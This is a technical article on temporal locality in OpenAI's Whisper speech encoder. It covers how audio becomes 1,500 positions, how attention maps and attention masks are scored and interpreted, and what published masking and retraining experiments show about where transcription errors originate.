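# Temporal locality in the Whisper encoder: how far each audio position looks, and what that allows when tracing transcription errors

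## How the Whisper encoder divides audio into positions, and four meanings of locality

Whisper is a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in September 2022 with public code and weights. It transcribes recorded speech in the original language or translates it into English text. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) describes how the model was trained on 680,000 hours of internet audio with matching transcripts. Whisper's encoder converts 30 seconds of sound into 1,500 vectors (lists of numbers), one for every 20 milliseconds, and its decoder produces the transcript from those vectors.

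Temporal locality is the degree to which each of the 1,500 vectors reflects the sound at its own moment rather than the rest of the audio. The encoder's design lets every vector draw on the whole 30 seconds, so the vector for second three may also contain information from other times. This affects where an engineer should look for the cause of a transcription error. If the speaker says "fifty" and Whisper writes "fifteen", the engineer can examine the vectors at the time of that word if they are local, but otherwise the cause may lie ten seconds away.

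"Local" can mean at least four things here, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the encoder works.

### From waveform to 1,500 positions

Whisper first resamples a recording to 16,000 samples per second. It then computes a log-mel spectrogram, a table of the sound's energy in each frequency band at each moment. The energy is on a logarithmic scale, and the bands are spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them. Each column of the table, called a mel frame, comes from a window of 400 samples (25 ms), and the window moves forward 160 samples (10 ms) at a time. The original models use 80 bands. The current code in the usage example of OpenAI's *Whisper* takes the number from each model, so newer models may use a different number.

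Thirty seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second is 480,000 samples. With one mel frame for every 160 samples, that gives 3,000 frames. The code released by OpenAI (2022) uses these constants. It pads shorter recordings with zeros, which amount to silence, until they are 30 seconds long.

Two convolutions of width three come next. A convolution computes each output from a few neighbouring inputs, using the same weights throughout the recording. The first convolution gives one output for each of the 3,000 mel frames. The second moves two steps at a time, which leaves 1,500 outputs, the encoder positions. *Moonshine* (Jeffries, King and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a rival speech model, describes the same reduction as a factor of 160 in the spectrogram and 2 in the convolutions, or 320 in all, which again turns 480,000 audio samples into 1,500 positions. Radford and colleagues round Whisper's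 timestamps to multiples of 20 ms to match the spacing of these positions.

A position's time is its index multiplied by 0.02 seconds, so position 150 is at 3.0 s and the last position, 1,499, is at 29.98 s.

After the second convolution, position 150 depends on 65 ms of audio. It is computed from outputs 299, 300 and 301 of the first convolution. Output 299 uses mel frames 298 to 300, and output 301 uses frames 300 to 302, so position 150 depends on five mel frames, 298 to 302. The centres of the first and last frames are 40 ms apart, and each frame covers 25 ms of sound, so together they span 40 + 25 = 65 ms. The outermost few milliseconds contribute little because the window's weights taper to zero at its edges.

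The Whisper paper and code both give the convolution width of three used in this arithmetic, and a parameter count confirms it. *ASR Personalization in Pathological Voice* (Giaimis, Katkov and colleagues, 2026) reports 535,296 parameters for the two convolutions in tiny, the smallest Whisper model. Two width-3 convolutions with 80 input bands and output vectors of 384 numbers have the same total: (80 × 3 × 384 + 384) + (384 × 3 × 384 + 384) = 535,296.

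Neighbouring positions share much of their input. Position 151 depends on frames 300 to 304, three of which also feed position 150. This overlap makes adjacent vectors look alike even before any attention, regardless of what the model has learned. The Fourier transform routine that the code calls centres each frame on its nominal time by default, so position 150 covers roughly 2.968 to 3.032 s. Treating it as the slot from 3.00 to 3.02 s puts its centre 10 ms too late. That error hardly matters for a word, but it may matter for a sound as short as the release of a *t*.

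Before the first layer, the encoder adds a position code to each vector. This code is a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values that differs for each index. Without it, the later layers would have no information about order. The code marks absolute position in the window, so the same word gets different codes at 3 s and 20 s.

### What happens inside the layers

The vectors then pass through a stack of identical layers, each with a self-attention step followed by a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

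Self-attention is the step in which positions exchange information. From its own vector each position computes a query, a key and a value, which are three shorter vectors. The weight that position i gives to position j depends on how well the query of i matches the key of j:

w(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the length of the query, and the sum runs over all 1,500 positions, so the weights for any one position add up to 1. Position i then receives the weighted average of all the values. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. In OpenAI's code, the encoder applies no mask, which would block attention between some pairs of positions. Each position can therefore attend to both earlier and later ones, and position 150 can take information from position 1,400 as directly as from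 position 149.

The MLP processes the vector at each position separately, so it moves no information between positions. It expands the vector to four times its width, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to the original width. The units in the expanded middle are the neurons, and each has a value, its activation, at each of the 1,500 positions. Attention and the MLP both add their results to the existing vector rather than replacing it, so what the convolutions put into position 150 has a direct path to the last layer, though later additions can obscure it.

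| | tiny | large-v3-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder layers | 4 | 32 |
| Heads per layer | 6 | 20 |
| Width of each vector | 384 | 1,280 |
| Neurons per layer | 1,536 | 5,120 |
| Decoder layers | 4 | 4 |

The figures for tiny come from Radford and colleagues, and the neuron counts are four times the widths. On its model card, OpenAI describes *whisper large v3 turbo*, a faster variant of the largest model, as "the exact same model" as large-v3 except that the decoder has 4 layers instead of 32. The table therefore uses the encoder figures that Radford and colleagues give for their large model. For a single recording, tiny produces 24 attention maps (4 layers times 6 heads) and turbo produces 640. Because the encoders differ so much in size, a finding about tiny is weak evidence about turbo until someone repeats the test on turbo.

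The decoder generates the transcript one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it uses the text generated so far and, through cross-attention, the encoder's output. Cross-attention follows the formula above, except that the query comes from the text and the keys and values come from the 1,500 final encoder vectors. Each cross-attention head therefore produces 1,500 weights for every token, one for each encoder position. The largest weights seem to mark when the speaker said the word, but they may not do so reliably, because the vector at each position may contain information from elsewhere in the window.

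Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated sounds. Researchers therefore also use sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. This set often has many times more directions than the vector has dimensions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions at once. Ideally, each direction then corresponds to something a person can name, such as a nasal consonant or background music. Here, "feature" means either a neuron or one of these directions. A feature's activation at position 150 depends only on the vector at position 150. This makes it simple to plot features against time, but an activation may not come from the sound directly beneath it on the plot.

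### Two ways for distant audio to get in

Self-attention is the obvious route. The other one comes earlier, in the spectrogram, and is easy to miss.

After taking logarithms, the code finds the largest value in the whole spectrogram, sets a floor 8 below it, and raises every lower value to that floor. The logarithms are base 10 and measure power, so 8 units correspond to 80 decibels. The code then adds 4 to each value and divides by 4. If the largest value in a clip is 1.0, the floor is −7.0, and a faint trace of an *f* at 5 s with a value of −6.5 stays above it. If a door slam at 25 s increases the maximum to 2.0, the floor rises to −6.0 and the trace is raised to match, so its final value changes from −0.625 to −0.5. The convolutions then receive a different input at 5 s, before any attention is applied, even though the sound there is the same.

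This isn't apparent from the paper alone. Radford and colleagues write that they scale the input globally to between −1 and 1, with a mean near zero across the training data. In the code, the range is −1 to 1 only if the loudest value is 0. If the loudest value is 1.0, the range is −0.75 to 1.25.

This channel carries only one number, the peak level, and affects only the values near or below the floor, so it cannot transmit words from one end of the window to the other. The effect is greatest in the padding. Digital silence falls below the floor in any clip of ordinary loudness, so every padded frame takes the floor's value, which the loudest moment of the speech determines. The channel also interferes with experiments. A researcher who silences the last ten seconds of a clip to see whether position 150 changes may also remove the peak, and so alter the input at position 150 directly. Computing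 the spectrogram once and editing that, with the floor held fixed, avoids the problem.

How far away the peak can lie depends on how much audio the program passes to the spectrogram function. OpenAI's usage example first cuts or pads the clip to 30 seconds, so the peak is the loudest point in that window. If a program computed one spectrogram for an hour-long file and cut it up afterwards, a noise in minute 50 could set the floor for minute 2. *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders* (Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke, 2026) describes a detector that must work without later audio. The paper identifies the normalisation as one of the ways later audio can affect a frame, so the detector recomputes the spectrogram from the audio so far for every 160 ms chunk.

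### Four meanings of locality

Attention locality means that attention weight falls mainly on positions close in time. It is a property of the weights w(i, j), which an attention map shows directly.

Effective context, a term used in the title of *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models* (2025), is the stretch of input that noticeably changes a position's vector. The model can always use the full 30 seconds, but it may use far less, and the only way to find out is to change the input. Each experimenter also has to choose a threshold for what counts as noticeable.

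Content locality means that the information about a sound is held at the positions that coincide with that sound. It fails if, for example, the evidence for a vowel at 3.0 s is held in the vectors at 3.4 s.

An activation span is the run of consecutive positions over which a feature stays active. A feature that fires for five positions in a row has a span of 100 ms.

Locality in one of these senses does not guarantee locality in another. Suppose a feature is active whenever the speaker is a woman, and position 150 falls in the middle of an *s*. The vocal cords do not vibrate during an *s*, so the 65 ms around that point contain no pitch, one of the main cues to a speaker's sex. The feature may still be active there, and a simple classifier could then predict the speaker's sex from that one vector. In that sense the information is at a single position. But it came from vowels before and after,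 perhaps over several seconds, so the effective context is long. The activation span may last as long as she talks. Content locality also fails, because the vector at the *s* now contains information about other sounds.

Attention can be local in every layer even when a position's vector depends on distant audio, because each layer can pass information further along. If every head gave weight only to positions within half a second (25 positions) on either side, information could still travel half a second per layer, or 2 seconds over tiny's 4 layers and 16 seconds over turbo's 32. The reverse also happens when a head puts most of its weight on distant silence whose value vectors are close to zero. The attention map then looks global, but the position's vector hardly depends on anything far away. A long activation span doesn't imply a long context either. A feature that responds to mains hum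 will stay active for the full 30 seconds of a humming recording, even if each activation depends on no more than the 65 ms around it.

The speaker example is invented, but Sharon and colleagues measured something close to it. They left the 12-layer encoder of Whisper-small unchanged and trained a linear classifier to decide from a single 20 ms position whether a speaker's turn was ending. Their data were 59.5 hours of labelled telephone conversation in five languages. In one condition, the encoder processed the whole example, which ran up to 1.3 seconds past the end of the turn. In the other, each position's vector could depend only on audio up to the end of its own 160 ms chunk. They scored the classifier by how often it ranked a position near the end of a turn above one from the middle of a turn, where guessing gives 0.5. Withholding the later audio lowered the score by about 0.07.

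So the end of a turn can be read from a single position, but some of the information comes from later audio, much of it presumably the silence that follows. The 0.07 does not measure how far ahead the useful audio lay, or how much of it came through attention rather than the convolutions or the shifting floor, because the restricted condition blocks all of these routes at once.

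## Reading attention maps for distance

An attention map shows only self-attention, which is one of the routes that Sharon and colleagues blocked together. Each head's map for a recording is a 1,500 by 1,500 grid, where the cell at row i and column j holds the weight w(i, j). A head that attends to nearby positions produces a bright diagonal from top left to bottom right. If every position attends to the same moment, the map has a vertical stripe at that moment's column.

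A researcher can get attention maps from a single pass through the model, without retraining or changing it. They are the easiest evidence on locality to collect, and the claim that Whisper's encoder is local began with one such map.

### Scoring a single head

The simplest score is the mean attention distance, which is the sum of each row's weights multiplied by their distances |i − j|, averaged over the rows. In Whisper, each unit of distance is 20 ms. A head that spread its weight evenly over the whole window would score 500 positions, or 10 seconds.

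Two heads can have the same mean attention distance but distribute their weight very differently. A head that gives 95% of its weight to its own position and 5% to a position 1,000 steps away has a mean distance of 50 positions, or 1 second. A head that puts all its weight 50 positions away has the same mean. The share of weight within w positions distinguishes them. With w = 25, or half a second, the share is 0.95 for the first head and 0 for the second.

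Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers*, proposed a score called diagonality. It divides each row's mean distance by the largest distance possible from that row and subtracts the result from 1, which gives the row's centrality:

C_i = 1 − (Σ_j w(i, j) · |i − j|) / max_j |i − j|

Diagonality is the average of C_i over all rows. Here are all three scores for an invented head with five positions:

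| Row | Weights on positions 1 to 5 | Mean distance | Largest possible | Centrality | Share within 1 position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.950 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.933 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.900 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.933 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 2.0 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.56 | | 0.843 | 0.90 |

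In row 5, half the weight is on position 1, four steps away, so the mean distance is 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the centrality is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The head's diagonality is still 0.84. Rows 1 to 4 all have the same mean distance but different centralities, because the mean is divided by the largest possible distance from each position, which is smaller for positions in the middle.

Diagonality can range from 0 to 1, but a head that spreads its weight evenly over a long sequence already scores 5/4 − ln 2, or about 0.56, so published scores are better compared with 0.56 than with 0. Zhang and colleagues trained their own 12-layer recogniser, with four heads per layer, on 81 hours of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*, and averaged each head's diagonality over a test set. The lowest layer averaged 0.575, hardly more than even spreading would give, and the top layer averaged 0.925. Heads within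 a layer also differed widely. In layer 6, two heads scored above 0.98 and the other two scored 0.69 and 0.63.

Even a centrality of 0.925 is less local than it sounds, because the score is relative to the length of the sequence. In Whisper's 30-second window, a row with that score would have a mean distance of about 1.1 seconds in the middle of the window and 2.2 seconds at either end. Alastruey, Ferrando and colleagues (2022) objected to a related measure for this reason in *On the Locality of Attention in Direct Speech Translation*, and counted their windows in positions instead. The share of attention weight within a stated number of milliseconds is more useful for tracing an error to a moment of sound.

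Some researchers report entropy, which measures how evenly a head spreads its weight. *Masked Autoencoders with Multi-Window Local-Global Attention Are Better Audio Learners* (2023) treats high entropy as a sign of global attention. A head with low entropy can also attend to distant positions. In a text model, *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) reports that the head with the largest mean distance, 14.2 tokens, had one of the lowest entropies. It concentrated its weight on single words in repeated phrases, which were often far apart.

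### The map of Whisper tiny

The locality claim comes from Ellena Reid's post *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (EllenaR, 2023), where she wrote that "encoder attention is highly localized". Her evidence was a single attention map that combined all four encoder layers of the unmodified Whisper tiny model.

To combine them she adapted a rule from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*:

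R_next = R + Ā·R

R is a table of how much each position depends on each starting position. Before the first layer it is the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, because no position has yet received anything from another. Ā is one layer's attention map after multiplying each weight by its gradient and averaging the products over the layer's heads. The gradient is the rate at which a chosen model output changes with that weight. Chefer and colleagues discard negative products before averaging. EllenaR calls her version of the rule a rough equivalent and leaves that step out of the formula.

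After two layers the rule gives

R = I + Ā₁ + Ā₂ + Ā₂·Ā₁

The last term covers relays, in which information passes through an intermediate position. If position 140 attends to position 130 in layer 1, and position 150 attends to position 140 in layer 2, then some information from 130 has reached 150. An attention map of a single layer cannot show this indirect path.

EllenaR's combined map has a narrow diagonal up to about position 500, or 10 seconds, where the speech ends. After that, every position attends back to the end of the speech. The last position in the window therefore attends to a point 20 seconds earlier, so her phrase "highly localized" fits only the part of the map that contains speech. The later positions can inflate a head's mean attention distance. If each speech position attended only to itself and each later position only to position 500, the mean would be 0 over the speech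 and 333 positions, or 6.7 seconds, over the whole window. A score for a padded clip should leave out the padded rows, or at least report them separately.

Part of the diagonal comes from the rule's identity matrix, which puts a 1 in every diagonal cell before any attention enters the calculation. Even an untrained model would produce the line. The 1s are justified because each vector carries its own content forward from layer to layer, but only the width of the line and the blankness around it are evidence about attention. The map also depends on which output supplies the gradient. Whisper produces a separate output for every token, and EllenaR's post does not specify which one she used.

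In the comments on the post, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda asked whether she had measured how far each head attends. He predicted that most heads, but not all, would be highly local. He reasoned that some heads must attend further than 1.5 seconds, because her transcripts had begun to deteriorate when she limited each position to the 75 nearest on either side (1.5 seconds).

EllenaR agreed. She looked at each head's attention pattern and found that about four of the six heads in each layer were highly local. She could restrict those to 10 positions (0.2 seconds) on either side. One or two heads per layer were less local, and she attributed the damage to them. In another reply, she wrote that a few heads per layer do all the mixing of information between positions. She gave no scores for individual heads.

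This considerably revises the headline claim. Four to eight of tiny's 24 heads attend to distant positions, and one such head in a layer is enough to bring in distant audio. These heads are easy to miss in an averaged map. If four heads spread their weight evenly over the nearest 21 positions and two spread theirs evenly over all 1,500, each cell near the diagonal of the averaged map gets about 0.032 and each distant cell about 0.0002. The distant cells would look blank on almost any colour scale, though together they hold about a third of the weight.

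The only other published look at tiny's encoder maps is *analysis of whisper tiny using sparse autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum. Its author plotted the first head of each layer for one recording, had the language model Claude describe the plots, and checked the descriptions. The diagonal was thin in layer 1 and wider in layers 2 and 3. In layer 4, the weight was concentrated in the top-left corner, with some vertical stripes. The author concluded that attention is extremely local except in the last layer. In a padded clip, though, the top-left corner of the map corresponds to the speech.

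The widening is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found, which was that the upper layers were the most diagonal. One head per layer is too few to conclude much from this difference. Using a single recording may be less of a problem. *Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers* (2020) sorts heads into diagonal, vertical and global, and reports that a head's maps look similar in this respect across recordings. However, it studied different models, which were trained without transcripts.

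Nobody seems to have published a head-by-head survey of a larger Whisper encoder over a test set. For another audio encoder, *Masked Autoencoders with Multi-Window Local-Global Attention Are Better Audio Learners* reports the average entropy of each head over a whole validation set, along with mean attention distances for the first and last layers. A similar survey of large-v3-turbo would involve 1.44 billion attention weights per recording, but a program can reduce each map to a few scores as the model runs, so storage is not a major obstacle. For now, the figure of four local heads in six applies only to tiny.

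### Why weight is not influence

An attention map shows the attention weights but not the value vectors they multiply. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5. The map would show the first as nine times as strong as the second, even though its contribution is smaller.

An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing to add at some position can learn to put them where the values are close to zero. *Outlier Reduction with Gated Attention for Improved Post-training Quantization* (Wagner, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) plots a head of this kind in Whisper large-v2. Nearly all its weight was on the token that sets the task to transcription, and that token's values were small, so the head changed almost nothing. The head is in the decoder's 31st layer,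 and the plot covers one recording. The paper reports similar patterns across the decoder's layers and heads but shows no encoder head.

Researchers who study language models call such a position an attention sink, which *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes as a token that attracts far more attention than its meaning warrants. Even a sink with unimportant content can matter to the model. In language models the first few tokens usually serve as sinks, and *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) notes that performance collapses when a mask hides them. Masking them shifts their attention weight to other tokens, whose value vectors are not small.

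This complicates the exchange between Nanda and EllenaR. Nanda's inference holds, because a mask can only do damage if some heads had weight outside the band. But those heads may not have been carrying information. They may have been putting their weight on distant silence, and the mask may have forced that weight onto nearby speech. EllenaR's statement that the heads mix information between positions needs a further test, such as checking the size of the value vectors at the positions they attend to.

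Her combined map is less vulnerable to this problem than her count of heads. The gradient of an output with respect to w(i, j) is the value vector of j multiplied by the output's sensitivity to what position i receives. If the value vector is near zero, so is the gradient, and the cell fades from the map. The raw patterns for each head have no such correction.

Separately, reach builds up over stacked layers. If all of tiny's heads were as narrow as EllenaR's local ones, a vector in the last layer could still contain information from up to 0.8 seconds of audio in each direction through attention. With heads that narrow, the limit for the large encoder's 32 layers is 6.4 seconds.

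A narrow diagonal may even indicate that the vectors are not local. Zhang and colleagues argue that attention in the upper layers of their model stayed on the diagonal because the lower layers had already gathered the necessary context. When they retrained the model with no attention in the top two layers, the character error rate rose from 3.5% to 3.6% on one test set and stayed at 4.6% on the other. Removing attention from the top six layers raised the rates to 4.2% and 5.3%, respectively. If they are right, the top layer's diagonal is very weak evidence of how much audio each vector reflects.

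Alastruey and colleagues dealt with the value problem by mapping contributions instead of weights. For each pair of positions i and j, they measured the length of the vector that j adds to i. For i's contribution to itself, they included the vector i already had. They used a 12-layer speech encoder, not Whisper, and trained it to transcribe English and then to translate it. About 65% of the total contribution lay on the main diagonal, so they had to hide it in the plots to make anything else visible. The first three layers were the least local.

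Alastruey and colleagues also chose a window for each layer, widening it until the average contribution further out stayed below a threshold. For translation into German, layer 3 got a window of only three positions, yet 30% of the contribution came from outside it, spread so thinly that no single distance stood out. They warn that such maps can mislead, since a layer that is not very local may still show a clear diagonal. Even in layers 4 to 12, with windows of 5 to 21 positions, between 13% and 23% of the contribution came from outside.

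Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) come closest to a survey of larger Whisper models in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*. They tested the unmodified base, small and medium models on 1,000 French recordings, averaging over heads when they used attention weights. French *livre* (book) and *livres* (books) sound the same, so a transcriber has to get the spelling from a cue such as *le* or *les*. They asked how much of the cue's sound reaches the encoder's vectors for the noun.

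Besides attention weights, they used value zeroing. In one layer, they set the value vectors at the cue to zero and measured how much the layer's output at the noun changed. This leaves the queries, keys and attention weights unchanged, an advantage that Mohebbi points out in *Quantifying Context-Mixing in Speech Transformers*, a tutorial based on the paper. Deleting the cue from the input would also have changed the weights.

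In Whisper, the spoken cue contributed little to the noun's encoder vectors. The decoder chose the noun's spelling mainly from the cue it had already written. The method can detect mixing, because it showed the cue contributing strongly to the noun in the middle layers of wav2vec 2.0 encoders, which have no decoder. This is better evidence of locality in Whisper than any heat map, but it concerns one kind of grammatical information over short distances. The cue was often only a word or two from the noun, and words in these recordings lasted 369 ms on average.

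## Restricting how far attention can reach

An attention mask stops every position in every layer from attending beyond a chosen limit, and the researcher then examines the resulting transcript. This is a blunter intervention than value zeroing, which removes one word's contribution to one layer.

Most measurements with masks come from engineers who want live transcription. An encoder with full attention needs the whole recording before it can start, while one with limited attention can process speech as it arrives. *Moonshine v2* (2026) also notes that the computation for limited attention grows in proportion to the length of the audio, while for full attention it grows with the square of the length.

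### How a mask works

The mask adds a number M(i, j) to each score q_i · k_j / √d before the softmax, which turns scores into weights. M(i, j) is 0 if position i may attend to position j and minus infinity if it may not. Since exp(−∞) is 0, a forbidden position gets no weight, and the remaining weights still add up to 1. The researcher applies the mask to every head in every layer, runs the model with its parameters unchanged, and compares the transcript with the one produced without the mask.

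As with attention sinks in language models, masking one position moves its weight onto the others. Suppose a position has a score of 2 for itself, 1 for its neighbour and 3 for a distant silent position. Unmasked, the weights are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. With the silent position masked, the first two become 0.73 and 0.27, so the nearby contributions triple. This alone could break the transcript, even if the silence carried no information.

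Multiplying the attention weights by 0 or 1 after the softmax removes only the distant contribution and leaves the nearby weights at 0.24 and 0.09. If a clip is transcribed correctly with this version of the mask but not with the usual one, the displaced weight caused the error. No published test on Whisper seems to compare the two masks.

### Bands and blocks

A banded mask lets each position attend only to the k nearest positions on either side. A block-diagonal mask cuts the window into blocks and forbids attention between them. A block-causal mask also cuts it into blocks, but lets each block attend to all earlier ones. One formula, which appears in *X-Pred MeanFlow for Streaming Token-to-Mel Speech Decoding* (2026), a paper on generating speech, covers all of these:

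M(i, j) = 0 if −P ≤ b(j) − b(i) ≤ F, and −∞ otherwise

Here b(i) is the index of the block containing position i, which is i divided by the block length and rounded down. P and F are the numbers of earlier and later blocks that a position may attend to. The mask is block-diagonal when P and F are both 0, and block-causal when F is 0 and P is high enough to cover the window. With blocks one position long and P = F = k, the mask is banded.

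A banded mask limits how far each layer can attend, but information can travel further through successive layers. If each layer can attend k positions each way, the reach after L layers is L × k positions each way. With k = 75, tiny's four layers can reach 300 positions, or 6 seconds, each way. Turbo's 32 layers could reach 2,400 positions, more than the window holds, so the same mask doesn't stop any position from influencing any other. Limiting turbo to 6 seconds each way would require k = 9.

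Attention's reach doesn't grow this way under a block mask, because every position in a block can attend only to positions in that block. The table shows which positions can influence position 740, at 14.8 s, through attention.

| Mask | After 4 layers | After 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Banded, k = 75 | 440 to 1,040 | 0 to 1,499 |
| Block-diagonal, 15 s blocks | 0 to 749 | 0 to 749 |
| Block-diagonal, 5 s blocks | 500 to 749 | 500 to 749 |
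| Block-causal, 5 s blocks | 0 to 749 | 0 to 749 |

Position 740 is near the end of a block under any of the block masks, so it can draw on several seconds of earlier audio but only 0.2 seconds of later audio. A position at the start of a block has the opposite problem, unless the mask is block-causal. A little information still crosses the borders, because the convolutions carry about 30 ms over each one and the spectrogram's floor depends on the loudest moment in the clip.

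If each chunk of audio can attend to even one later chunk, the total lookahead again grows with every layer. *Selective Lookahead for Attention-Based Streaming ASR* (Jia, Tamm and Van hamme, 2026) works through this case for a 12-layer encoder that processes audio in chunks of 768 ms. One chunk of lookahead per layer adds up to 12 chunks, or 9.2 seconds, by the top layer. The paper avoids this growth by keeping more than one version of each chunk. The current chunk can attend only to a version of the next chunk that was computed without any later audio, so the total lookahead stays at one chunk however many layers there are.

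L × k is an upper limit, and much less information may arrive from that far away than from nearby. *Stacking SWA Notes* summarises an article by Guangxuan Xiao, who argues that repeated averaging in language models spreads information slowly, like a blur. If every head in tiny spread its weight evenly over its band of 151 positions, and information travelled only through attention, about two-thirds of the combined weight after four layers would still come from within 1.7 seconds of a given position, though the limit is 6 seconds.

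### Masking the unmodified Whisper tiny

EllenaR applied banded attention masks to Whisper tiny, without retraining it, and printed the transcript of one short clip from the interview show *Hot Ones* at each mask width. The unmasked transcript has 14 words: "hot ones. The show where celebrities answer hot questions while feeding even hotter wings." The table shows how many of those words stayed in place at each width.

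| k | Reach per layer | Reach over 4 layers | Words kept | Changes to the sentence | Added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 15 s | whole window | 14 | none | none |
| 100 | 2 s | 8 s | 11 | "while feeding even hotter" becomes "what feeding, eating hot" | "I am Shana Evans. I'm Join Today." |
| 75 | 1.5 s | 6 s | 7 | "hot ones" missing; "where celebrities answer" becomes "with celebrities and their"; ending as at k = 100 | "Hi, I'm Shannon, and I'm joined today." |
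| 50 | 1 s | 4 s | 6 | "hot ones" missing; "answer" becomes "enter"; ending becomes "what leading, what leading, what are we" | none |
| 20 | 0.4 s | 1.6 s | 0 | all missing | "I'm joined today" |
| 10 | 0.2 s | 0.8 s | 0 | all missing | none |

EllenaR labels the unmasked run k = 750, presumably because 750 positions on either side make up the window. But k = 750 spans the whole window only for a position in the middle. The first position would need k = 1,499 to attend to everything.

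At k = 75, which EllenaR's own blog version describes as a tenfold reduction, half of the 14 words in her transcript are wrong or missing, including the name of the show. Even at k = 100, three words change. These results don't support her heading for the experiment, which says that constraining the window has "minimal effects on performance". She may have meant only that the gist survives, which it does at both widths, but tracing a wrong word requires the exact wording.

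The added sentences are harder to interpret because EllenaR does not say whether anyone speaks them in the clip. They probably are spoken, since the host of *Hot Ones* is Sean Evans. The timing also fits if her attention map comes from the same clip. Speech in the map lasts until about 10 s, but the 14 words should end by about 6 s, since she places "hot questions" at 3 to 3.5 s in another experiment. That leaves time for an introduction. If the sentences are spoken, the unmasked model skipped speech that the masked one partly transcribed, which makes the unmasked transcript a poor standard for judging the others.

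The added text could also be a hallucination. Whisper was trained on internet audio, which may well have included episodes of the show, so the decoder could have produced an opening it learned in training. Listening to the clip could settle this.

Lost speech context doesn't obviously explain the damage at k = 100, because a reach of 8 seconds each way still lets a position in the middle of 10 seconds of speech receive information from all of it, directly or through intermediate positions. But the mask completely cuts off most of the padding from the speech. In EllenaR's unmasked map, every padded position attends back to the end of the speech. At k = 100, positions after about 18 s can receive nothing from the speech, and the decoder still has access to them. Masking only the speech positions, and then only the padded ones, would show which restriction matters.

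A limit of k = 10 on all 24 heads produced an empty transcript. EllenaR reported no degradation when she applied the same limit to only the local heads, but she showed no transcripts for that test.

### How much of the damage comes from the mask being new

An unmodified model was trained without the mask, so it may fail under one because its later layers receive vectors unlike those they were trained on, even if the permitted audio would have been enough. Results from Jia and colleagues partly separate this effect from the effect of losing audio context. They trained their encoder, which is not Whisper, on about 360 hours of read English and made this comparison on 95 recordings.

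A mask that let each chunk use all earlier audio but nothing later raised the word error rate (WER) from 6.4% to 23.8% in a model without fine-tuning on chunks, and from 5.5% to 9.0% in a model with it. Those are increases of 17.4 and 3.5 percentage points. The fine-tuned model had also had more training, so the comparison isn't fully controlled, but a gap this large suggests that most of the first model's extra errors came from unfamiliarity with the mask. Tiny may likewise need less distant context than EllenaR's transcripts suggest.

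### Retraining turbo under block masks

Durmus, Okan and colleagues (2025), in *WhisperKit*, retrained the encoder of large-v3-turbo under several attention masks. WhisperKit is a system from the company Argmax for running Whisper on Apple devices. They used self-distillation, in which the original model supplies the targets for its masked copy. The audio came from Common Voice 17, a public collection of volunteers reading sentences aloud. A mask that hid all later positions proved too strict, so they switched to block masks.

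They tested each version on two English speech datasets. LibriSpeech test-clean contains clear audiobook readings, and Earnings22 contains company earnings calls with a wide range of accents.

| Mask | LibriSpeech test-clean WER (%) | Earnings22 WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.93 | 11.55 |
| Block-diagonal, 15 s | 2.25 | 12.85 |
| Block-diagonal, 10 s | 3.39 | 13.86 |
| Block-diagonal, 5 s | 25.58 | 39.75 |
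| Block-causal, 5 s | 2.32 | 12.89 |

Argmax chose the 15-second blocks. A block of padding no longer depends on the speech, so the software can compute its vectors once and reuse them, and the encoder's running time on a laptop fell from 612 ms to 218 ms. Durmus and colleagues say this version stays within 1% of the original's WER. On Earnings22 the difference is 1.30 percentage points, so the claim is wrong there even if 1% means one percentage point. Relative to the original, WER rose by 17% on LibriSpeech and 11% on Earnings22.

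The LibriSpeech result for 15-second blocks is weaker evidence about context than it seems. Jia and colleagues count 52,600 words in the set's 2,620 recordings, an average of 20 words each, which take seven or eight seconds to read. Most recordings therefore fit inside the first block, so the mask separates their speech from the padding but rarely from other speech. Earnings calls are long enough to fill the window, so Earnings22 is the better test of whether the encoder needs more than 15 seconds of context.

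### Why 5-second blocks fail

With block-diagonal attention, shortening the blocks from 10 seconds to 5 raised the LibriSpeech WER from 3.39% to 25.58%. The block-causal version, which also used 5-second blocks but could attend to earlier blocks as well, had a WER of 2.32%. It had no access to later blocks either, so missing that audio can't explain the block-diagonal version's high WER.

That doesn't mean later audio is useless, because a position at the start of a 5-second block can still attend to almost 5 seconds of it. *On-device Streaming Discrete Speech Units* (2025) reports that, in other speech encoders, windows covering only the past or only the future did significantly worse than two-sided windows of the same size.

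Access to earlier blocks may restore the seconds of audio the encoder needs to adjust to a voice or a noisy room. It also gives the second half of a word access to the first half when a block border splits the word, and lets the padding receive information from the speech again.

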